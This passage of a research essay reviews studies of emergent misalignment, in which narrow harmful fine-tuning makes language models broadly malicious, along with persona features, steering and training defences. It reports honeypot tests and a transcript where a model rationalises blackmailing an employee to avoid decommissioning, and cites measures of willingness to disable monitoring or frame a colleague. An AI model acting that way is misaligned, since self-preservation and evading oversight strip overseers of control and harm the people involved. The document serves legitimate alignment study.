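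In the second row, the code is just as insecure, but writing it no longer distinguishes the two characters. This would explain why Betley and colleagues saw no broad change when the user wanted the code for teaching. Inoculation prompting uses the same reasoning. It adds to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour.

The third row represents a penalty. If training makes unrequested insecure code less likely, the Assistant looks slightly less like a malicious character, and the weight falls by about half. The account closest to labelling theory therefore does not predict that penalties as such create a bad self-label. A man punished for theft remembers stealing, and the punishment reminds him of it. In the persona selection model, only the conduct that training makes more or less likely counts as evidence, so the fact that the AI once produced the penalised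 answer does not count against it.

On this account, a penalty can still do harm if the scorer makes a mistake. Suppose the model puts a 10% weight on an unhelpful character, who refuses 70% of the time when a user has lost the password to their own account, and a 90% weight on a helpful character, who refuses 10% of the time. If the scorer wrongly marks down the help and the model learns to refuse, the weight on the unhelpful character rises to 44%. With these invented figures, the unjust penalty changes the Assistant's character far more than the just one did, and it produces the timid chatbot the developers wanted to avoid.

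All this models the theory, not gradient descent, which adjusts the weights without applying Bayes' rule to a list of characters. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning is roughly this kind of updating and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Betley and colleagues' results also suggest that it is too strong. Their model trained on thousands of examples and still gave mostly acceptable answers, whereas two examples are enough to make the imaginary model almost certainly malicious.

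### "I don't know" and "I can't say"

A penalty leaves room for other answers, and the account also bears on which of them developers should encourage. Marks and colleagues give the example of a system prompt, the instructions that a company places before a conversation, which may tell the model to keep them confidential. If a user asks about these instructions, the Assistant can claim not to know of any or say that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is untrue, and training on it should favour a character who is more willing to lie. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend the second. The same argument counts against letting the chatbot pretend not to understand email passwords.

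Marks and colleagues suggest that if developers train an assistant to deny that it has any moral status, the model may portray it as a character who privately believes otherwise, has to lie about it, and resents the company. They derive this prediction from the account and cite no experiment that compared the alternatives.

### Traces of character inside the model

If the account is right, training on bad answers should strengthen a representation of bad characters that the model already had. Researchers can look for this in the activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Some patterns in these numbers, called directions or features, correspond to particular concepts. To test whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers use a technique called steering, in which they add the pattern to the activations, or subtract it, while the model writes.

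Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied this method to GPT-4o at OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, and it became broadly misaligned, as it had with insecure code. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the roughly 1,000 whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

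Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm. Models trained on absurdly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more satirical answers than models trained on plausible errors. This fits the account rather well, because somebody who tells you never to see a doctor seems more likely to be joking than somebody who gets a dose subtly wrong. Wang and colleagues warn, though, that they understand little about how such features combine to produce behaviour.

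They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, with a scorer that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has. In its written reasoning, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained this way sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. So a model can acquire something like a label from scores alone, although these scores rewarded bad answers rather than penalising them. Written reasoning may become a poorer source of such evidence as models get better at solving problems without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

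Two further results from Wang and colleagues bear on how far to trust the arithmetic. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature already rose substantially, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Something about a model's character can evidently shift before its conduct does. In another experiment, 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad misalignment produced by 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example were a separate piece of evidence, and a bad one counted for more than a good one, offsetting the insecure code would have taken more than 6,000 good examples.

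### Where the characters come from

Wang and colleagues started from features that had changed in a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of research by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes a method that starts from a trait instead. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite. The persona vector is the average activations in the first case minus those in the second. Steering with the evil vector makes the model talk about unethical acts, and similar vectors make it flatter users or invent facts. Training a model on wrong answers to maths problems strengthened all three traits.

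The researchers also added the evil vector to the activations while training the model on bad data, then removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushed the model towards evil, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the model kept more of its good behaviour. Its score on a standard test of knowledge barely fell. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the method against flattery and fabrication in three models also changed which requests the models refused, by an amount that depended on the trait.

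If the persona selection model is right, these directions should exist before fine-tuning begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different stages of its training. They extracted persona vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and those early vectors still steered the finished assistant. The evil vector's effect did not weaken during imitation training. It weakened only at the next stage, when developers trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. This is consistent with the third row of the table, since such training makes the worse answer relatively less likely. However, the strength of this effect measures how easily researchers can push the model towards evil, not how evil the model is without steering.

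Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features in four open models. They found many stories about villains and domination. They tidied up these texts, paired them with suitable requests, and fine-tuned the models on them, but this did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misalignment was under 5%, in a model that had become incoherent about a third of the time. When they instead fine-tuned on new requests and answers that another model wrote from the same documents, the rate reached about 10% with far less incoherence.

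As one possible explanation, Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant, and that machine-written answers do this efficiently. A novelist who reads about a murderer doesn't conclude that her own hero is one. But the researchers could not tell whether the format of the examples or some quality of machine-written prose caused the difference, so their result is at most compatible with this explanation.

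### Removing the character also removed the act

Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closest to testing whether act and character can be separated inside a model. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned open model from Alibaba Cloud, process the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including medicine and code, and found that the differences lay in largely overlapping directions, which together form what Nadaf calls a shared persona subspace.

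Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the shared directions from its activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning it on bad advice, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions help cause broad misalignment, at least in this model.

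But the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The model's adherence to the bad advice it was learning fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Nadaf had set a limit beforehand of five percentage points on the drop. None of Nadaf's interventions produced a model that gives the bad advice it was trained to give and otherwise behaves well, which would be the equivalent of Braithwaite's good person who has done a bad thing.

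This matters because developers hope to correct a harmful act without changing the model's character. If a model learns to give reckless medical advice largely by becoming a reckless character, suppressing the advice may also change the character. That would be welcome if the character improved, but developers would have less control over what else changed.

Nadaf gives good reasons not to rely too much on the collapse. Both measurements came from the same judge's alignment ratings, so anything that raised those ratings everywhere would make the narrow behaviour seem to disappear. The deletion may also have left the model unable to portray any bad character, which would make it less useful to novelists. And deleting the directions only once the bad training was over removed about a third of the misalignment, so the finished model's misalignment did not depend on them alone.

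Betley and colleagues' teaching examples separated the harmful act from the model's character, but Nadaf could not reproduce that contrast in the model's ordinary answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what the persona selection model predicts. A more sensitive measure, of how the first training step shifts probabilities, showed a small difference in the predicted direction. Training on either version pushed the model towards misaligned answers, as did training on ordinary, harmless chat.

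### How much the account leaves out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. On one extreme view, the model is like the laws of physics in a simulated world. It has no aims of its own, and all purposeful behaviour comes from the Assistant. On the other, the model is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, which AI researchers call a shoggoth. Improving the Assistant's character would be enough to make the system safe in the first case but not in the second.

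Some of Marks and colleagues' own observations don't fit the simplest version of their view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to toss a coin. Heads leads to a task Claude tends to prefer, and tails leads to one about poisoning a water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the model before fine-tuning showed no such preference. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the Assistant's lines, although the researchers think the Assistant's traits may simply have carried over into the rest of the text.

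They also suspect that the evidence from inside models makes their theory look stronger than it is, because researchers may find it easier to interpret features that survive from pre-training than features that fine-tuning creates. They add that more reinforcement learning could give a model aims that belong to no character, though they had not noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew considerably.

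Another of their examples complicates the advice about honest refusals. Imagine a model that can write two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or it might write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so neither character is lying in the second case, but the system still withholds information it could have given the user. A developer who checked only for a dishonest character would miss this.

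## Two views on which the model acquires no bad self-image

The persona selection model explains a broad change in conduct as a change in which character is speaking. Two other accounts of emergent misalignment don't involve a new character. The first holds that a bad lesson spreads to similar cases. A child who learns to write "recieve" will probably write "decieve" too, and we can explain this without supposing that she now thinks of herself as a bad speller. The second holds that harmful training damages the character developers had already given the model and puts nothing coherent in its place.

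### Harm spreads to similar requests

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is possible to predict, before any harmful training, which questions a model will later answer badly. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about health, money or extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and data. To choose test questions, they told a small model to be evil, gave it 2,000 requests from real chatbot users, and kept the 822 it could answer harmfully.

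They measured distance in the model as it was before the harmful training. They ran each training request through it and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the request's last token. The average of these lists of numbers, called the centroid, marks the centre of the training data. They recorded the same activations for each test question and calculated

distance = 1 − (a · c) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

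where a is the list for the test question and c is the centroid. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A distance near 0 therefore means that the model represents the question much as it represents a typical training request.

After the harmful training, a second model scored each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance from the training data, put them in groups of up to 20, and calculated the rank correlation between each group's distance and its average score. This correlation is −1 if the score falls with every increase in distance and 0 if there is no such trend. The correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. For the same models before harmful training, it averaged −0.07, so the nearby questions were not simply ones that draw bad answers from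 any model.

The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the scores. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between single questions, and Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used individual questions and a different statistical method. In that study, activations from before the harmful training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. Li and colleagues also found that when they added a random token or two to the end of a question, scores for the different versions spread over 50 points or more, and distance did not predict which versions would do worst.

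Two requests can be alike in topic or in what the user wants done. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested these separately, with training data written for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Bad behaviour learned in training spread more strongly to the same task in another topic than to another task in the same topic. It also spread strongly between advising and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do. If this holds generally, a chatbot that has learned to give harmful advice about email accounts is more likely to go wrong when giving financial advice than when summarising an article about email security.

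Li and colleagues cut misalignment by 52.5% on average by rewriting conversational training data as programming exercises with the same content. In one example, an assistant that had said it liked out-of-tune recorder solos instead wrote a function that returns the same sentence. A defender of the persona selection model could reply that a sentence inside a function is weaker evidence about the speaker than the same sentence in conversation.

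Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation more directly, by comparing the fine-tuned models with models they had instead told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning installs a general evil persona, all three should misbehave in the same situations. Over four models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the eight answers. But the models differed widely. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the instruction to be evil gave −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning (−0.65), while in Gemma-3-27B it gave +0.69.

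The comparison is evidence against the idea that narrow training makes a model a villain in every situation, but it is compatible with a bad character that appears more readily in situations like those in the training data. The distance between the test questions and the training data helps predict where a change will appear, but it cannot explain why the change is for the worse. The answers in the training data determine what the change is. Betley and colleagues' secure-code models also trained on programming requests, so the test questions were presumably about as far from their training data, yet those models did not become misaligned.

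### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If a single bad character were behind every case of emergent misalignment, it should leave a similar trace in each model. Li and colleagues looked for this trace by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations during good answers from its average during bad ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the resulting directions for medical and financial training were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical training and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Deleting the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while deleting the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

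This seems to contradict Nadaf, who found persona directions shared by four fields, including code. However, Nadaf extracted those directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, and compared only three models after such fine-tuning, all of which had learned to give bad advice, on medicine, finance and sport. Their activations changed in very similar ways, scoring 0.90 on a similarity measure where matched random changes score 0.11. When Nadaf combined two kinds of bad data, finance and sport together had more effect than their separate effects would predict, but neither combination involving code did.

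Haseeb and Tahir (2026) add similar evidence in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, again from medical, financial and sports advice. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Three of the five heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in three versions of a small Qwen model. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one, though the test used only nine questions.

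Where the studies overlap, they largely agree that models trained on bad advice come to resemble one another and that models trained on insecure code look different. The remaining disagreement is partly about method, since Nadaf used identical answers and Li and colleagues compared different ones. A direction found from different answers may reflect style and content as well as malice, as Haseeb and Tahir warn about their own. Those differences could obscure a malicious component common to code and advice, but this does not readily explain why deleting the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. It would help to apply Nadaf's method to a strongly misaligned code model, because Nadaf's own code-trained models were only weakly misaligned.

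### Why a narrow lesson costs more

It is odd that a model trained only on bad medical advice becomes misaligned in general, rather than just learning to give bad medical advice. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offered an explanation in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues describe it in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), general misalignment requires a smaller change to the model's weights than misalignment in only one field, and the general solution is also more stable.

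An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that only two weights matter. The general weight g affects all advice at full strength, while the medical weight m affects only medical advice, at a fifth of the strength:

tendency to give bad medical advice = g + 0.2m

tendency to give other bad advice = g

Both weights start at 0, and training has to raise the first tendency to 1. Changing only m would require m = 5, while changing only g would require g = 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect, so it ends up at about g = 0.96 and m = 0.19. This also raises the tendency to give other bad advice to 0.96, although every example was about medicine.

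The explanation depends on the general weight being the stronger one, and the persona selection model offers a possible reason for this. A model that has already learned to write reckless characters can use one of them to produce reckless medical advice, whereas training would have to build a character who is reckless only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad change is easier to learn, whatever it consists of, so their result is less of a rival to the persona account than Li and colleagues' is.

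Simply varying the course of training does not seem to produce the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the size of the training steps in several patterns. No pattern taught the advice equally well with meaningfully less harm elsewhere. Developers can instead add a term that holds the model to its old answers outside the target field:

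L(θ) = −Σ_target log p_θ(y | x) + λ · Σ_other D_KL(p_θ(· | x), p_θ₀(· | x))

Training minimises L. The first sum runs over the examples the model is supposed to learn, as in ordinary imitation training. The second runs over requests from other fields. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, whose weights are θ₀, and is zero if they have not moved. A larger λ penalises this movement more. In the example above, any change in g now adds to L, so if λ is large enough, training has to use m instead.

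Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tried this on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on harmful medical advice and used about 300 helpful and harmless conversations for the second sum. Adding those conversations to the training data as ordinary examples did not protect the model's general behaviour and made it slightly worse. Using them in the constraint term worked better than most of the six other methods they tried, but settings that protected general behaviour more also made the model learn less from the medical data.

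The choice of requests for the second sum matters a good deal. Kaczér and colleagues calculated the divergence on the harmful training data, which hinders the model from learning what it is supposed to learn. They also tried mixing in harmless examples amounting to 5% of the data. They chose some at random and others because the original model gave their answers a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad medical advice.

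| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Divergence term on the training data | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The model in the last row gives the bad medical advice it learned and behaves acceptably almost everywhere else, which is close to the separation that Nadaf could not achieve. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and general questions may miss misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. The divergence term can also block harmless learning. When Kaczér and colleagues taught a model arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings, ordinary training brought it to 30% correct on the first such level, but training with the term left it at zero. They add that a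 narrow solution in Soligo and colleagues' work did not last, because the misalignment spread after a little more training without the constraint.

The advice to a designer is to choose the training data carefully and constrain what the model learns from them. Looking for bad acts in the data will not be enough. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer for it to check, and these answers were always correct. The model got better at arithmetic but also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, including about capital cities and medicine. Zhang and colleagues saw broad misalignment after training on human answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more of it, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

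For the email chatbot, the second sum would naturally use legitimate requests similar to the penalised one, such as a request to recover one's own password. Less similar examples may not help. In the arithmetic experiment, training the model to correct users about capital cities did not stop it from agreeing with their incorrect arithmetic. On this view, whether a correction condemns the answer or the model matters only because different words make different training data. But nearly all the evidence for this view comes from adding bad behaviour, so using the constraint with a penalty is an extrapolation.

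### When the existing character comes apart

Becker's master status displaces a person's other identities. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead describe models whose old identity weakens without any single new one taking over. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Besides insecure code and bad advice, these included unpopular tastes in art and music, which are harmless but still produce the effect. They then asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times.

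Before this training, a model's answers fell into one or two groups of similar statements. Afterwards, most of the models gave dozens of distinct answers and often failed to name their real developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. It still described itself correctly in ordinary conversation, and its answers varied widely only when the researchers asked for them as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

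A second test asked models to distinguish their own summary of a news article from one by Claude. After harmful training, nearly all did little better than guessing, including the GPT-4.1 model that could still say who it was. This skill may have little to do with deeper self-knowledge, and Tagade and colleagues do not rely on it being more than a measurable ability.

To test whether the loss of identity contributes to misalignment or merely accompanies it, the researchers trained models on the same summary task with random answers marked as correct. In Qwen and Seed, this increased misalignment whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure those. The results suggest that confusion about identity is partly responsible for the misalignment. But the random answers also taught the models to answer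 arbitrarily, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with random answers to a question unrelated to identity.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the damage goes beyond the Assistant to the model's ability to keep any characters distinct. They had four families of models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before training, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code.

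The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 ÷ (average standard deviation of repeated ratings by the same character on the same statement)

so that a character who keeps changing its mind has a low R. Robustness fell by 75% on average after insecure code. It also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability is a general effect of fine-tuning. This is a difficulty for any account on which instability by itself makes a model harmful. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's robustness fell by 57% after secure code, yet its answers to open questions scored as well for alignment as the original model's.

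Two other findings are harder to attribute to fine-tuning in general. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the characters gave low ratings to caring for others and to fairness. Most models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, rated almost every moral concern highly, including these two, which does not look like the selection of a villain. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The number of effective directions in the last layer fell 10.5% from the original model's, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, though, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point.

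### Damage to one character or selection of another

Nadaf's results are difficult to explain by damage alone. A model that became misaligned only because persona directions were added still gave coherent answers at least 98% of the time, so it could answer in a recognisably bad way without first being damaged. The persona directions overlap considerably with a direction that marks the model's default assistant character, as one might expect if harmful training works by weakening that character. But broad misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf removed this overlap from the persona directions and deleted only the remainder during training.

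But these studies measure different things. "Who are you?" mainly tests whether a model can name itself and its maker, and a model might name a different maker every time while giving equally reckless advice. The questionnaires test role-play, and Nadaf's judge rated answers to ordinary questions. Costa and Vicente's count of directions cannot rule out that all the characters became darker by the same amount, because the count would stay the same. They accept that the Assistant may become darker while the characters also blur together, and the evidence fits that combination better than it fits damage alone.

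The damage account has an advantage in explaining repair. Askin and colleagues found that although misalignment spreads mainly to similar tasks, good examples from almost any task or topic reduced it to near zero. That is easier to understand if the good examples restore something the model already had. Tagade and colleagues trained misaligned models further on recognising their own summaries, on correct financial or medical advice, or on general knowledge. In GPT-4.1, the average over four measures of misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 in every case, close to the original model's 0.03. Ordinary benign data thus worked about as well as self-recognition training, and in Qwen correct advice worked better.

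Reversal may depend on whether the new training restores an ability that the harmful training had impaired. Practice at counting words helped Qwen models that had become worse at counting, but not the one trained on bad medical advice, which had become better at counting.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about quick cures for misalignment. They trained a model alternately on risky and sound financial advice, and at first 40 sound examples seemed to cure it so thoroughly that further risky advice had no effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Length is unlikely to explain all of Tagade and colleagues' results, because the counting and self-recognition tasks both have very short answers,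 and only self-recognition helped the medical model.

Prevention depended more on the kind of benign training. When Tagade and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 this training first, only self-recognition reduced all four measures of later misalignment: false answers, harmful answers to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. In Qwen, starting with correct financial or medical advice made misalignment worse after later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition was the only preparation that never did substantial harm, though it was not always the best.

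On this view, a designer should strengthen the model's settled character before any training that might disturb it. Besides self-recognition, Tagade and colleagues suggest mixing the original model's descriptions of itself into risky training data. Adding these descriptions protected GPT-4.1 well against harmful data about unpopular tastes, but less well against insecure code, which had left the model's self-description largely intact.

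One of Tagade and colleagues' results complicates their advice. Qwen's software normally adds a line telling the model that it is Qwen, and removing this line during harmful training reduced the misalignment, by more than half for risky financial advice. They infer that a clearly defined character gives harmful training something to change, so developers should make the character robust as well as clear. The similarity account explains the result more simply. If the line was present in the tests but absent from training, the test prompts were less like the training data, so less of the harm would carry over. Training the model without the line and then testing it with and without the line would show which explanation is right.

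## The view that character should be trained and should answer for its acts

Tagade and colleagues advise strengthening a model's character before risky training, which assumes that the character affects what the model does. If so, a bad answer is evidence about the character that produced it, and developers who treat the two separately ignore that evidence. An old philosophical argument also holds that blaming an act makes no sense without blaming the person who did it.

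### Hume on what makes an act blameworthy

David Hume made this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Acts are brief, he wrote, and if an act came from nothing lasting in the person's character, there is nothing left to blame once it is over. He thought that we praise or condemn acts as signs of people's motives. This explains why we blame people less for what they do in ignorance, and less for a hasty act than for a planned one, which reveals more about them. It also explains why we forgive people who repent and reform. The act made them guilty only as proof of their bad principles, and it stops being proof once those principles change.

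On this view, if Braithwaite's good person has done a bad thing, either the act was poor evidence of their character or they have since changed. Hume does not support separating acts in general from the character of the people who do them. If the chatbot gives the email instructions once in a million requests, through an unlucky run of random choices, there is little to correct. But if it gives them whenever a user sounds jealous, the fault lies in the tendency that produces those answers.

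A training penalty fits Hume's account better than most human punishments do. It acts on the weights that produced the answer, so it changes the disposition directly and leaves nobody to suffer for a past act. But Hume doesn't settle how broad the disposition has to be. A tendency to help jealous users with email accounts may last as long as the weights do and still be much narrower than what we ordinarily call a character. The rival accounts of emergent misalignment disagree about whether a given bad answer reveals a narrow habit or a general untrustworthiness, and we can't settle that by arguing about blame.

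People also blame acts that are out of character. A kind man who humiliates a waiter has done wrong, even if his friends are astonished and he never does it again. A defender of Hume can say that the act reveals a cruel streak his friends had missed, but if every bad act proves a bad trait by definition, we learn nothing about the man from this argument.

### Excuses that protect a good self-image

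Labelling theorists worried about what happens to people who come to think badly of themselves. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), Gresham Sykes and David Matza had the opposite worry, about people who do wrong without coming to think badly of themselves. They pointed out that delinquent boys often feel guilty, admire honest people and regard some victims as off limits. This was evidence against the view, held by many sociologists at the time, that such boys belonged to a subculture that had reversed respectable values. Because the boys accept the rules they break, they need a way to break them without thinking of themselves as criminals.

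Sykes and Matza described five ways a boy can justify breaking rules he accepts. He can deny responsibility, because he was drunk or fell in with the wrong crowd. He can deny that he hurt anyone, since he only borrowed the car. He can decide that the victim had it coming, or that the police who accuse him are corrupt themselves. Or he can plead that he owed it to his friends. Sykes and Matza argued that boys use these justifications before the act as well as after it, and that they make the act possible. Becker drew on their account in *Outsiders* when he discussed how people who care about the rules come to break them.

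If Sykes and Matza are right, protecting an offender's good opinion of himself can make offending easier. But their claim that the excuse comes before the offence has been hard to establish. Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research on it in 2005 and found that many studies could not show which came first. In interviews in Liverpool for *Making Good* (2001), Maruna had also found that people who had given up crime often insisted that their real self had been good all along. They blamed circumstances for much of what they had done, but they took charge of what they would do next. Those still offending tended to feel doomed to it. Interviews can't establish that seeing themselves this way caused people to reform, but it evidently did not prevent them from doing so.

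So the same statement may have different effects before and after the act. Saying "that wasn't the real me" afterwards may help a man who is trying to stop offending, but saying "this won't be the real me" beforehand gives him permission to offend. A developer who wanted to spare a model a bad self-label might train it on text explaining that its harmful answers come from flaws in the training process and are no reflection on it. The model would then have learned a standard excuse of the first kind, available whenever a harmful answer was one of its options.

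Models already produce excuses of this sort. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which an AI system at a fictional company has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. The model acknowledges that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but it calls the matter an ethical grey area and cites its main directive, which it could not serve if it were decommissioned. This fits what Sykes and Matza called an appeal to higher loyalties. One transcript cannot establish that the excuse caused the conduct, since a model may write a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

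### Anthropic's written account of Claude's character

Anthropic tries to shape Claude's character and conduct together. In training, it uses *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. They wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and they mostly prefer cultivating good judgment to laying down rules. They acknowledge that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to talk the model out of, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions where a mistake would be too harmful.

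One of their reasons for limiting the rules comes close to labelling theory. They believe that training even a narrow behaviour often broadly affects the model's understanding of who Claude is. In their example, Claude learns to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user. Claude may then conclude, "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself", and that trait could appear in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

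Nobody in this example has done anything harmful or accused Claude of anything. Claude's bad self-label comes from a safety rule it obeys. This differs from Becker's account, in which other people successfully apply the label. The example is closer to the persona selection model, and it resembles the unjust penalty that made the imaginary chatbot unhelpful. Becker would still have recognised the lesson that people who make rules help to produce the conduct they later complain about. Askell and colleagues present the example as a risk and report no experiment on it.

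Their remedy is to explain the rules, ideally well enough that Claude could have worked them out for itself. Explaining a rule changes what following it shows about the follower's character. A counsellor who refers a suicidal caller to a doctor because the caller needs one is showing concern, but one who refers every caller because the manual requires it may be protecting himself. The explanation helps only if the rule fits the case, because no reason will make a pointless referral look considerate.

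Askell and colleagues' position on mistakes is very close to Braithwaite's. They want Claude to take ownership of what it has done and learn from it, but without self-flagellation. That rules out both the excuses Sykes and Matza described and the despair of Maruna's persistent offenders. But Braithwaite's reintegration also requires amends, a closing ceremony and people whose respect the offender values. Claude can do part of this within a conversation, for example by admitting that it gave someone the wrong tax deadline and supplying the right one. It will usually have no memory of the mistake in the next conversation, so any lasting lesson depends on whether its developers train on the case. Hume would look for proof of reform in that lasting change and give little weight to the apology.

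Askell and colleagues rank supporting human oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments because training is imperfect and a version of Claude could have harmful values without anyone noticing. Claude is supposed to keep to this ranking even when it feels sure of its own reasoning. Anthropic thus tells Claude that it is good but still treats its conduct as evidence that it might not be. The respectful community that Braithwaite describes also disapproves of bad acts, but it doesn't consider that the offender may never have been a decent person.

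The document itself labels the model, mostly in flattering terms. In Kamins and Dweck's research, children praised for the kind of person they were were more vulnerable to a later failure. Similarly, a model trained to regard itself as good might draw the wrong conclusion from evidence that it had behaved badly. Teaching it to own its mistakes without self-flagellation is a sensible safeguard, if training can instil that.

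### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether teaching Claude why an act is wrong works better than teaching it to avoid the act. They were responding to misconduct that Claude 4 models sometimes chose in honeypots, fictional tests that tempt a model to blackmail an employee, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Nearly all of Anthropic's earlier safety training had been ordinary chat, without the software tools available in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model was treating the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on how AI systems behave in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

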